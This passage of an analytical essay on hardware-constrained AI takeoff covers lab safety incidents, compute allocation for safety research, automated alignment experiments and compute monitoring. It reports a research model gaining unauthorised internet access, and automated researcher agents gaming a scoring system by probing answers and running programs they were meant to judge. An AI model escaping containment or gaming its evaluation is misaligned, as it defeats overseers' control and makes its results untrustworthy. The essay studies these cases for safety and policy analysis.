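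In another incident on 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its large run, one of its research models gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and again paused training of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI barred internet access and had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

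On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

Developers did use the time, and made considerable sacrifices to do so. The September incident also seems to have been much less serious than the one in July, and the response quicker, as we would expect if iteration were working. But two incidents are too few to establish a trend. Both companies also acted only after real systems had been breached, and most of the changes they described concern containment and monitoring. Better containment gives developers more time to study a misaligned model, but they still have to change the model itself.

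OpenAI's decision in August to slow the release of its Astra model was a partial exception, because the company acted on what the model might be able to do. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. The article also notes that in February Anthropic weakened an earlier commitment to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's ability to control it.

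A company that pauses development gives up some progress so that its staff can make corrections. A hardware shortage also gives developers time, but everyone keeps working and every available chip stays busy, so nobody has to stop and look for failures. However, extra engineers add little to capabilities when chips are the bottleneck, so moving 150 of them to safety work would slow a company's progress less than it would if engineers were scarce. Whether managers would do this depends on how much they care about safety, which a chip shortage doesn't change.

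### How many corrections fit into a window

If one correction takes about seven weeks, as OpenAI's did in the summer, there is time for about four in six months and about 22 in three years. These numbers vary a lot by type of failure, mainly because some failures take much longer to notice than to fix.

| Example from 2025–26 | Time from failure to response | Rounds in six months | Rounds in three years |
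|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September incident | 11 days | About 17 | About 100 |
| OpenAI's July incident, up to the restart of its large training run | About 7 weeks | About 4 | About 22 |
| Anthropic's earliest incident, including the months before anyone noticed | About 20 weeks | 1 | About 8 |
| The gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters | About 11 months | None | 3 |

Rounds also differ in what they achieve. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, existing tests can reveal 90 of them, and each round removes half of the detectable flaws that remain. The first four rounds remove about 84 flaws, leaving about six that the tests can reveal and ten that they can't. The next 18 rounds remove only those six. After the fourth round, a single round that produced a new kind of test would be worth more than all the later rounds with the old tests.

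This example leaves out the new flaws that each capability level can bring, and these would make the later rounds more valuable. If the safety window contains six new levels, four rounds are too few for one correction per level, while 22 allow three or four. A longer window would then matter a great deal, even though each level's easiest flaws disappear quickly.

Faster corrections could partly replace a longer window. If AI reduced a seven-week round to one week, a seven-month window would fit about 30 rounds, which is more than would fit in three years at today's speed. Some steps would be hard to shorten. If a correction requires training a new leading model, the training alone takes about three months, so a seven-month window has room for two such corrections at most. Developers can make many repairs to an existing model much faster, but the effects of those repairs are the least certain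 to carry over to its successor.

### What rivals and misusers do with the same time

While a developer spends time on safety, others can catch up. Chan and colleagues cite an Epoch AI finding from May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones. A developer can block dangerous requests to a closed model on its own servers, but it can't block requests to copies of an open model that other people run.

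The faster AI progresses, the further a four-month lag puts open models behind the leading ones. At the recent pace of tenfold growth in effective compute a year, that lag leaves them behind by a factor of about two. If effective compute grew a thousandfold in seven months, the factor would be about 50. If the same growth took six years, it would be about one and a half. With a constant lag, a slower takeoff therefore keeps the public, including people who would misuse AI, closer to the leading developers in capability.

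The lag might also change. If open developers are behind because they have less compute, and the gap in effective compute stays at a factor of two, the lag would grow to about eight months in the six-year case and shrink to about three weeks in the seven-month case. If they are behind mainly because they need time to copy the leaders' methods, the lag would probably stay near four months in both cases. How much a hardware limit would slow misuse depends on which explanation is closer to the truth, and the single figure from May isn't enough to tell.

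The important period for defenders starts when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability and ends when an open model has it too. If this period is four months, it leaves time for only two or three corrections of seven weeks each. A slower takeoff doesn't necessarily make the period longer, but it gives defenders more warning beforehand, because weaker versions of the ability appear earlier.

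This warning is most valuable where defences depend on slow physical work. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people must manufacture, distribute and administer vaccines. Two extra years could give them time to build factories and stockpiles. In cybersecurity, attack and defence are both mostly digital, so AI could speed them up together. Extra time would help less here, although many organisations are still slow to install security patches.

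A slower takeoff could also change who holds power. Davidson and colleagues argue that an explosion driven by software alone could concentrate power in one country or even one company, because whoever starts with the most chips and the best algorithms could pull far ahead. They also warn that the leaders of such a project might use AI to stage a coup. A full-stack explosion also needs chip factories, mines, construction and energy, so power would spread to many more countries and companies.

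The argument applies only if the takeoff depends on expanding industry. If AI automates software research while chips still arrive at the usual rate, the owners of existing data centres keep most of their advantage. Parts of the industrial chain are also highly concentrated, so a few more companies, such as ASML and TSMC, would gain influence, but the public would not.

Open models spread capabilities much sooner than new factories could, but mainly those that need only a few running copies, such as breaking into a computer network. In a hardware-constrained takeoff, open models would therefore spread many dangerous abilities widely, while large-scale economic and military power stayed with those who own chips. This combination is worse than "power more widely spread" suggests, because misuse becomes harder to prevent and the largest developers remain hard to check.

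Wider distribution has its own risks. Davidson and colleagues expect a full-stack explosion to involve China and the Gulf states more heavily, because they can expand industry quickly and have permissive regulation. Authoritarian governments may also find it easier to make their populations save and invest more. With more participants, it is harder for any one of them to dominate, but more of them have to be careful. Chan and colleagues add that the prospect of a rival gaining a decisive military lead could tempt a state to strike first. A slower takeoff gives governments more time both to negotiate and to plan an attack.

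Competition also limits how much of the extra time a leading developer can spend on safety without losing its lead. If a company is four months ahead and stops all progress for seven weeks, it gives up about 40% of its lead, and three such pauses would erase it. Real pauses lose less ground because much of the work continues, as it did at OpenAI in August. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work at around the same time because both had suffered similar incidents within a few months. Each therefore lost less ground to the other than it would have by pausing alone. A chip shortage would slow competitors together without such a coincidence, provided that it affected them about equally. If one had already secured its chips and memory under long-term contracts, the shortage would help it pull ahead.

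## How scarce compute is divided between safety and capability research

Safety researchers use the same chips as everyone else at an AI company. They use them to test models, examine what happens inside a network and try new training methods. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) treats a developer's compute as one stock with three competing uses: safety research, capability research (which makes models more able) and serving customers. The main scenario gives safety 5%, capability research 50% and customers 45%. Gan assumed these shares and did not measure them.

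If hardware limits slow the growth of compute, a fixed share of it for safety research also grows more slowly. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so a 5% share provides eight times as much compute after 18 months. If compute doubled only once a year, the same share would provide 2.8 times as much, and safety researchers would need 14% of the total to get the compute they had expected. They might manage with less, because capability research would slow down too. But the two may not slow down equally, since some kinds of research depend more on experiments than others.

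### Where extra thinking helps most

The production function for AI research as a whole can also describe a single field. If ρ is −0.4 and compute is fixed, unlimited thinking speeds up a field's work by at most about 5.7 times when compute has a weight of 0.5, and by at most about 56 times when the weight is 0.2.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) counts alignment, interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) and evaluation as safety research. These fields need very different amounts of compute. The table sorts the work into four kinds, and its last three columns show the pace of each as a multiple of today's. The weights and the assumption that ρ is −0.4 for all four kinds are only illustrative.

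| Kind of safety research | Main use of compute | Weight on compute | Pace with 10 times the thinking | With 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory and the design of audits | Very little | 0.05 | 8.3 | 250 | 1,800 |
| Interpretability | Running a model and analysing its internal activity | 0.2 | 5.2 | 32 | 56 |
| Evaluations | Running a model many times, sometimes for days | 0.5 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
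| Training experiments on frontier-size models | Training or retraining a leading model | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Capability research probably belongs between the last two rows. Ho and Whitfill's estimates of compute's share of research spending at OpenAI centre on about two-thirds, which gives a ceiling of 2.8. Plentiful AI labour would therefore help the safety research in the first two rows more than it helps capability research, and the research in the third row slightly more. Experiments on frontier-size models would fall further behind capability research.

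The share of compute that evaluations need is especially uncertain, because it depends on how rare a failure the tester is looking for and how long each run takes. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 100 runs, a tester needs about 300 runs. For a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs, the tester needs about 30,000. A safety team can manage that many short conversations, but if each run is an agent working for two days, the test could use a large part of the team's compute.

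Most projects also need more than one kind of work. Someone may devise an audit by thinking alone, but the audit protects nobody until it has worked on a leading model. Suppose 80% of a project's time goes to interpretability and 20% to frontier-size training experiments. If each part speeds up to its ceiling, the whole project runs seven to eight times as fast, and nearly all the remaining time goes to the training experiments.

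### What automated safety researchers have achieved

Two experiments at Anthropic in 2026 tested how much safety research AI can do when each trial takes little compute. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of weak-to-strong supervision (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). In this problem, a weak model teaches a stronger one, and the goal is for the student to outperform its teacher. The weak model stands in for people who must one day supervise AI smarter than they are. The score is 0 if the student only matches the teacher and 1 if it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80% with correct answers, a score of 0.5 means the student reaches 70%.

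Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. The Claude agents, which shared their findings and code on a forum, reached 0.97 after another five days. Their work took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000 in total. Both models in the experiment were small, with half a billion and four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so each training run took less than two hours.

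The 0.97 result overstates how well the agents did, because they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some exploited this by changing one answer at a time to find out which was correct. Others ran the programs they were supposed to judge, or noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right. Nobody on the team had predicted these tricks. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught using them, but unlimited scoring still lets agents fit their methods to the test.

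Results on new tasks are a better guide. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made programming results worse. Wen and colleagues also tried, on Claude Sonnet 4 and with Anthropic's own training systems, a method that had earlier scored 0.78. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They tested only one idea and suspect they applied it poorly, but this was the trial closest to real use.

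In a broader experiment in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*) had teams of five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, work on ten faults, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, the agents proposed training methods and tested them on a small model, using about 30 minutes on a single Nvidia H200 chip per method. A separate program rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general abilities. The best methods reduced all ten faults, and the improvement carried over to tests the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

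For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers got one attempt and couldn't revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Picking the best of that many inflates the result, since some scores are high by luck. On deception, the agents' methods closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the average human proposal closed 20%, but Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Starting from human ideas didn't help the agents.

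The study's costs offer some evidence on the real weight of compute. The study paid its human researchers $150 an hour, so eight hours of thought cost $1,200. Testing the idea took three short training runs, which would cost about $15 if an hour on the chip cost $10. That is about 1% of the total, far below any weight in the table. An agent cost about $4 an hour and needed at most about an hour and a half per method, or about $6. At the same assumed chip price, half an hour of training would cost $5. Automation therefore raised experiments from about 1% of the cost to nearly half, even though the experiments themselves hadn't changed. The agent's $6 also pays for chips. These sums leave out the cost of scoring each method and apply only to small models.

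In a trial closer to the frontier, the agents used Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours they tested over 50 solutions and raised its alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The winning solution used only about 2,400 training examples, so some corrections to a leading model may need little compute. But the agents trained the model to avoid the same ten faults the score measured, whereas Anthropic's full alignment training has to address many more.

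Chen and colleagues expect progress to slow on harder problems. Some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. They suggest training models to predict which corrections will work, so that researchers run only the most promising long experiments. If the predictions were good, researchers would need less compute.

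Compute-light work such as theory and audit design has a different problem, which is that many of its results are hard to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many vague tasks of this kind. Even without any deception, AIs doing this research could make systematic errors that neither people nor other AIs notice, and a developer would then be confident in an unsafe system. The 1,800-fold ceiling in the table assumes that a thousand new arguments are worth a thousand times as much as one, which is wrong if nobody can tell which are sound.

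In both experiments, Anthropic avoided this difficulty by choosing problems with a numerical score. It acknowledges that most alignment problems are less tidy and that its agents are not general-purpose alignment scientists. It hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents to judge vaguer work. For now, the evidence of large gains comes from research that takes little compute to test and is easy to score, and much of the most important safety research lacks at least one of these properties.

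### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The idea of automating alignment research is older than these experiments. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team aimed to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. OpenAI promised the project "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

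OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after creating it, and reassigned about 25 people. Both of the team's leaders left that month. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to the promised 20%. OpenAI's leadership repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker more recently reported that the team got only 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware.

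OpenAI denies breaking its four-year commitment, which runs until July 2027. In a 2024 letter to US senators, it said that the commitment covered safety work across the whole company over several years, and that the company was still honouring it. The announcement partly supports this reading, since it said many teams would contribute. But it also introduced the compute and the new team in the same sentence, and described the team as the company's main research bet on the problem. OpenAI could have settled the matter by publishing how much compute went to which projects.

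The promise was also smaller than it sounded. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a little at first and most of it in the last year. In every case, the 20% applied only to compute secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total compute then grew 2.2-fold a year, the rate Epoch estimates for 2025, 20% of the 2023 amount would be about 2% of the total by July 2026 and under 1% by July 2027. OpenAI could have kept the promise while using almost all its new compute for other things.

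The team's compute came from a budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and the team had to compete for any extra. Most of Kahn's sources said its access got worse after Sutskever lost influence in a failed attempt to remove chief executive Sam Altman, though one said the shortage had existed from the start. If a safety team's share of compute depends on one senior ally, the team could lose that share just when chips become most valuable.

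### Reserving compute for safety

Several proposals would replace such promises with rules. Gan lists a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and others to spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Gan also lists a plan from the AI Futures Project that sets minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research whose results are open to scrutiny.

Committing a third of a budget to safety research is different from committing a third of compute, because a company could meet the budget commitment largely by hiring people. That would help theory much more than frontier-size experiments. With ten times as much thinking as today, the formula implies that 10% more compute would speed up the work in the first row of the table by about 1% and the work in the last row by about 9%. A reserve of chips is therefore most useful for long evaluations and experiments on large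 models.

Gan asks whether extra compute for safety research should come from customers or from capability research. Suppose safety's share rises from 5% to 10%. If the extra compute comes from customers, they lose a ninth of theirs and new capabilities arrive on schedule. If it comes from capability research, that share falls from 50% to 45%. In Gan's model the pace of capability research varies with the square root of its compute, so it slows by only about 5%. The slowdown gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also delays better products and keeps people exposed to the risks of each level for longer.

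In Gan's model, whether it is better to take compute for safety research from customers or from capability research depends largely on whether capability researchers' chips can serve customers as soon as the takeoff ends. If they can, delay sacrifices a lot, and the compute should come from customers. If they can't, some should come from capability research too. The answer also changes if capability research uses more than 64% of compute. In one leading developer's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of compute spending is for something other than serving paying customers. On those figures, Gan finds that capability research is the better source whether or not its chips can serve customers straight away.

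Gan calculates that customer-funded safety research could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if AI is less dangerous. These numbers depend on assumptions about how dangerous AI is and how well safety research works, and nobody has measured either. Gan's advice on timing may be more useful. It says developers should spend a larger share on safety early in a takeoff, since knowledge gained early reduces the danger at every later stage. But if safety research quickly becomes more productive as the takeoff proceeds, a developer might do better to reserve a steady share. Productivity may well rise this way if researchers learn most from systems that don't exist yet, as defenders of a gradual takeoff argue.

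Public compute could support researchers outside the companies. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments offer compute allocations, tax incentives or prizes if companies have too little reason to fund safety research. Small-scale work needs little compute. The August experiment tested 1,601 methods, giving each about half an hour of training on one chip, so a public cluster with 1,000 such chips could repeat all the training in under an hour.

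Buying chips for outside researchers does less to support work on frontier-size models, because the chips are of little use without access to the models. The failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4 shows why outsiders can't assume that results from small open models will carry over to larger ones. A government could make model access a condition of subsidies or contracts, or ask companies to run outside researchers' experiments on their own machines. During a shortage, public purchases would also leave fewer chips for other buyers, which would slow capability research a little if the chips would otherwise have gone to it.

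Any rule that reserves a share of compute for safety research has to define safety research, and companies would be tempted to stretch the definition. The rule would also have to specify whether the share grows with total compute and whether old chips count the same as new ones. OpenAI's pledge left room for confusion about whether the share would grow, and according to the New Yorker, the age of the chips mattered too.

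### When safety research makes models more useful

The main objection to these proposals is that safety research can speed up the progress it is meant to make safer. A model that invents fewer facts or resists hidden instructions is also a better product. Inventing facts and following hidden instructions were both among the ten faults in the August experiment. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that general capability scores are closely correlated with compute, and recommended that developers of new safety tests report how closely the scores correlate with capability. If the correlation is high, a company could fill its safety quota with work it would have done anyway.

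Whether the reserve speeds up capability research on balance depends on where the compute comes from. Suppose a unit of compute spent on safety advances capabilities half as much as a unit spent on capability research. With Gan's starting shares, capability research effectively gets 52.5% of the company's compute. Moving five percentage points from capability research to safety lowers this to 50%, so capability progress slows despite the spillover. Taking the same five points from customers raises it to 55%, so progress speeds up. The objection is therefore a good reason to take the compute from capability research, but a much weaker argument against the reserve itself.

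Safer products also earn a company more money, which it spends on chips. A hardware limit weakens this indirect effect, because when factories are already sold out, extra revenue mostly raises chip prices or takes chips from a competitor. But safety research can still remove other obstacles during a shortage. OpenAI kept some of its training on hold in 2026 until it had better containment, so the engineers who built that containment also allowed capability research to resume.

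Some spillover from safety research into capabilities is worth accepting, because rivals will want to copy a fix that also improves the product. Reserving compute for safety adds most where companies have little commercial reason to do the work, such as searching for rare failures in long agent runs or testing whether a fix survives further training. Both take a lot of compute, and customers would not notice that a company had skipped them until something went wrong.

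## What monitoring of the compute supply chain can and cannot show

Outsiders can estimate how much compute the world has, and roughly how much it will have in two years, because chip factories and data centres take years to build and their owners announce many of them to investors. Outsiders find it much harder to learn what the chips are used for, because AI companies can keep secret how they divide them between safety research, capability research and customers. It is also much harder to learn how much more the same chips can do as algorithms improve.

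### From lithography machines to power connections

Observations early in the supply chain give the longest warning but are the least specific to AI. In the table, the warning is the time from when an observer can see a stage to when a developer can use the resulting compute. For the first four stages, it is a rough sum of the usual lead times.

| Stage | What outsiders can observe | Who knows more | Main uncertainty | Warning |
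|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML's sales and capacity plans | ASML and the chipmakers | How many machines will make AI chips | About 2 years from an order |
| Wafers | TSMC's spending and analysts' capacity estimates | TSMC and its customers | Estimates of 3nm capacity span about 10%, but AI's share is unpublished | 2–3 years for a new fab, 6–12 months for a wafer in production |
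| Memory | Suppliers' contracts, sales and building plans | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron and their customers | Some reported volumes are still under negotiation | Up to 4 years for a new factory |
| Packaging | Press reports of monthly capacity | TSMC and the chip designers | TSMC doesn't confirm the figures | About a year for planned capacity |
| Chip sales | Company revenue, prices and customs records | Chip designers | Most estimates have a twofold range | 6 weeks to 6 months |
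| Data-centre construction | Satellite images, permits and company statements | Owners and builders | 80% of power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 | 1 to 3.6 years |
| Power connections | Substations, generator permits and grid operators' announcements | Utilities and grid operators | Plans change, and backup generators can understate a site's power | Usually as long as construction |

An order for an extreme-ultraviolet machine suggests that a chipmaker expects more demand in about two years, but the machine can also print phone processors. By the time Nvidia has sold an AI chip, the chip's purpose is clear, but little warning remains. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that a chip goes into use between one and a half and six months after the sale.

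Data centres are unusual in giving a long warning that is also fairly specific. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the sites Epoch follows take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. But an observer still has to compare different stages of the supply chain. If packaging capacity will grow by half next year, the number of AI chips sold can't triple, however many data centres are under construction.

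Supply-chain forecasts have had some success. In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* used supply-chain bottlenecks to project that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to the equivalent of 100 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. At that pace, the total would have reached about 15 million H100 equivalents by the end of September 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* later estimated that companies had sold about 16 million by then. Forecasting six months ahead is an easy test, since many of those chips were probably in production when the forecast appeared, and the total at the end of 2027 will be a more useful one.

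### Public tracking in late 2026

Epoch publishes the most detailed open data on AI hardware. To estimate Nvidia's chip sales, it splits the company's reported revenue between chip models using comments to investors, then divides by an estimated price for each. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive said the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million newer Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch had estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its total was almost right, but it undercounted Blackwell chips, each of which counts as about 2.5 H100s, so its estimate of computing power was about 7% too low.

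Other companies disclose less. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives its least certain estimates for Amazon's chips, and most of its 90% intervals run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. It counts chips that are ready to install but may not yet be running, and the difference is large when the stock is growing fast. About 16 million H100 equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, but only about 12 million if it takes two.

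Monitoring shows the growth rate most clearly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Customs records give a rough picture of where chips go. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese figures.

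Epoch finds data centres through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. It estimates each site's power from permits and from the size and number of its cooling units, then estimates compute from that power and the likely type of chip. Epoch often has several sources for the same building. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147. By November 2026, its database covered an estimated 45% of the world's working AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. Coverage is best for large American sites. The database includes planned sites only once construction has started, so its information on future capacity mostly extends only two or three years ahead.

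Monitoring that tracks only electricity would underestimate growth in compute, because chips keep getting more efficient. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while Epoch found that the record for computing capacity doubled every seven months. These trends imply that compute per watt at the record sites grew by roughly 40% a year.

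Independent trackers also disagree. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* found that Epoch expected Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, to be the first to reach a gigawatt, whereas SemiAnalysis, a research firm, ranked the site fourth. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis sells the results of its data-centre model privately. Outsiders can't easily tell which forecast is right because they can examine Epoch's reasoning but not SemiAnalysis's.

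Estimates for a single AI company are even less certain, because most rent their chips, often under secret contracts. Using the electrical capacity OpenAI disclosed, Epoch estimates that the company had 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A second method, based on reported cloud spending, gives a similar figure of 1.64 million. But for the end of 2024, the first method gives 384,000 and the second gives 506,000. OpenAI's compute therefore grew 4.5-fold in 2025 by the first method and 3.2-fold by the second, a difference large enough to change conclusions about what caused an acceleration.

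### Declared use and undeclared compute

Governments could learn more than Epoch can if companies or other states agreed to inspections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states might confirm that everyone follows rules on large-scale AI, meaning work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. The working paper draws on 18 expert interviews and separates checks on declared use from the search for undeclared compute.

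Checking declared use means confirming that a developer produced its models and their outputs in the way it claims, and that those models, data and code have the required properties. For example, if a rule required a safety test before release, inspectors would have to confirm that the developer tested the right model and that the results were genuine. To search for undeclared compute, inspectors must account for all the work done at known data centres and establish that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large collection of chips spread over many places.

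The paper proposes six layers of verification, three of which monitor the hardware:

- security features inside the chips, which could record traces of what each chip does
- network taps, which could intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work
- analog sensors, which could measure power use, for example, to check that the declared work adds up to the total

The other three layers rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Each layer could in principle verify compliance on its own, so the system could still work if one failed. Satellite images and other public data would only supplement these layers.

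The personnel-based layers need little new technology, but their effectiveness is unclear. The hardware layers could give firmer evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect them to be unreliable until researchers solve many problems. Experts disagree about how long that would take. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, the most optimistic estimate for verification built into hardware is two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic is that it will never work between rival states. The board also notes that power meters and bandwidth monitors can't show what computation a chip is performing. Baker and colleagues would therefore combine sensors with other checks, such as repeating part of the declared work.

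Supply-chain totals help with the search for undeclared compute because subtracting declared chips from the number made gives an estimate of how many are unaccounted for. But the uncertainty in public totals is far larger than the number of chips in any single data centre, so they can't rule out an undeclared site. Manufacturers' sales records would reduce this uncertainty considerably.

Inspections could also help determine what is driving a takeoff by confirming the training-compute figures that Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish.

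### What a total can rule out

Supply-chain data give an upper limit on how much compute exists, but they do not show how people use it or how much algorithms have improved.

An estimate of how many chips a company has puts an upper limit on the size of its training runs. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at the 8-bit precision now common in training. If OpenAI had run all of its estimated 1.74 million H100 equivalents at full speed for 90 days, it would have completed about 2.7 × 10^28 operations, the most that any training run of that length on those chips could have used. But a run a tenth or a hundredth of that size would have looked the same from outside, and so would using every chip to answer customers' questions. Satellite images and customs records also would not show whether the company's researchers had then found a way to get the same results from half the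 operations.

For the same reason, supply-chain data alone can't show how much of a surge in capability came from hardware and how much from software. Suppose a developer's effective training compute rises 100-fold in six months while the world's stock of chips grows about 1.6-fold. If the developer's share of the world's chips and the share it uses for training both stayed the same, hardware contributed a factor of 1.6 and software about 63. But if the developer started with a ninth of the world's chips and used a tenth of those for training, it could in theory acquire the rest and use them all for training. Those changes would multiply its training compute by 90, and together with the growth in the world's stock they could account for the entire surge. No company could buy all the world's chips in six months, but smaller shifts happen all the time, and supply-chain data don't reveal them.

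### Signs that separate the two takeoffs

An observer needs signs that the two kinds of takeoff would affect differently. None is conclusive on its own.

| Sign | Hardware-constrained takeoff | Software-driven explosion | What could mislead an observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability growth compared with compute growth | Speeds up or slows down with compute, after a delay | Speeds up while compute growth stays steady | Companies can move chips from other work into training |
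| Compute needed for a fixed level of ability | Falls at a steady or slowing rate | Falls faster and faster | Some new methods work well only on large machines |
| Price of compute | Stays high or rises | May also stay high or rise | Demand from customers affects prices too |
| Share of research compute used for experiments | Rises once AI does most of the thinking | Stays steady or falls | It may fall in both cases while AI replaces human researchers |
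| Effect of a large new data centre | Its user's progress speeds up noticeably | Progress changes little | Outsiders often don't know who uses it |

Prices are the easiest of these signs to observe and probably the least useful. An extra chip is very valuable if AI designs more good experiments than a company can run, but it is also valuable in a software-driven explosion, because it can run a better AI researcher than it could a month earlier. High prices are therefore consistent with either case. Falling prices would be some evidence against a hardware limit if they weren't just the result of better chips replacing old ones, but this can be hard to tell. According to Epoch, the price of renting an H100 for a year fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to just over $2 in 2024, while the supply of AI chips was growing rapidly and customers were waiting for a new generation.

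The split of compute between experiments and AI researchers is more informative. Suppose AI does all the thinking at a company, which divides its research compute evenly between AI researchers and their experiments. Then running each AI researcher comes to take a tenth of the compute it did, while each experiment takes as much as before. With equal weights in the production function, the company makes the fastest progress by giving experiments 66% of its compute if ρ is −0.4, 50% if ρ is 0, and 18% if ρ is 0.4. If each AI researcher instead takes a hundredth of the original compute, these shares are 79%, 50% and 4%.

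The company would move compute towards experiments if experiments and AI researchers are complements, and towards AI researchers if they are substitutes. It can tell which way compute is moving from its own records, without an agreed measure of research speed. The calculation assumes that the company divides its chips sensibly and that AI already does the thinking in research. While AI is still replacing people, the share of compute that runs AI researchers will rise whether or not hardware limits the takeoff. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute used for its internal coding models is therefore not evidence against a hardware limit.

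### Indicators inside AI companies

AI companies hold the most useful evidence. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators of how far AI research has been automated and how this affects progress and human oversight.

| Source | Indicators | What they could add |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; comparisons of AI, people and mixed teams; tests of whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage; tests for misalignment; gains in compute efficiency | Efficiency gains measure software progress most directly |
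| Staff surveys | Reported productivity gains; AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Differences between teams could show which work remains slow |
| Working records | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work at each level of oversight; attempts by AI to subvert research | Time records could show whether people are waiting for chips or for ideas |
| Company records | Number of researchers and spread of their performance; division of compute; compute's share of research spending; actions AI may take without approval | The division of compute could show whether experiments or AI labour is growing |

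Compute efficiency here means the yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score. Large and sustained gains would be a sign that automation is speeding up software progress. The measure works best with several benchmarks, including hard ones, because a developer could get much better at one kind of task without improving at research.

Some indicators show automation without showing what limits it. A company that replaces staff with AI will have fewer researchers and spend a larger share of its budget on compute, whether or not experiments are holding it back. Compute's share would also rise if chips became more expensive. Chan and colleagues recommend combining indicators for reasons like these. For example, higher compute spending with faster efficiency gains would suggest software-driven progress, while higher spending with slowing gains and long waits for experiments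 would suggest a hardware limit.

These figures are commercially sensitive. The paper suggests that governments collect some of them in confidence and perhaps publish only industry totals. It lists the division of compute and compute's share of spending among the promising candidates for this. Outside groups could estimate the division of compute and the number of researchers from public sources, though less accurately.

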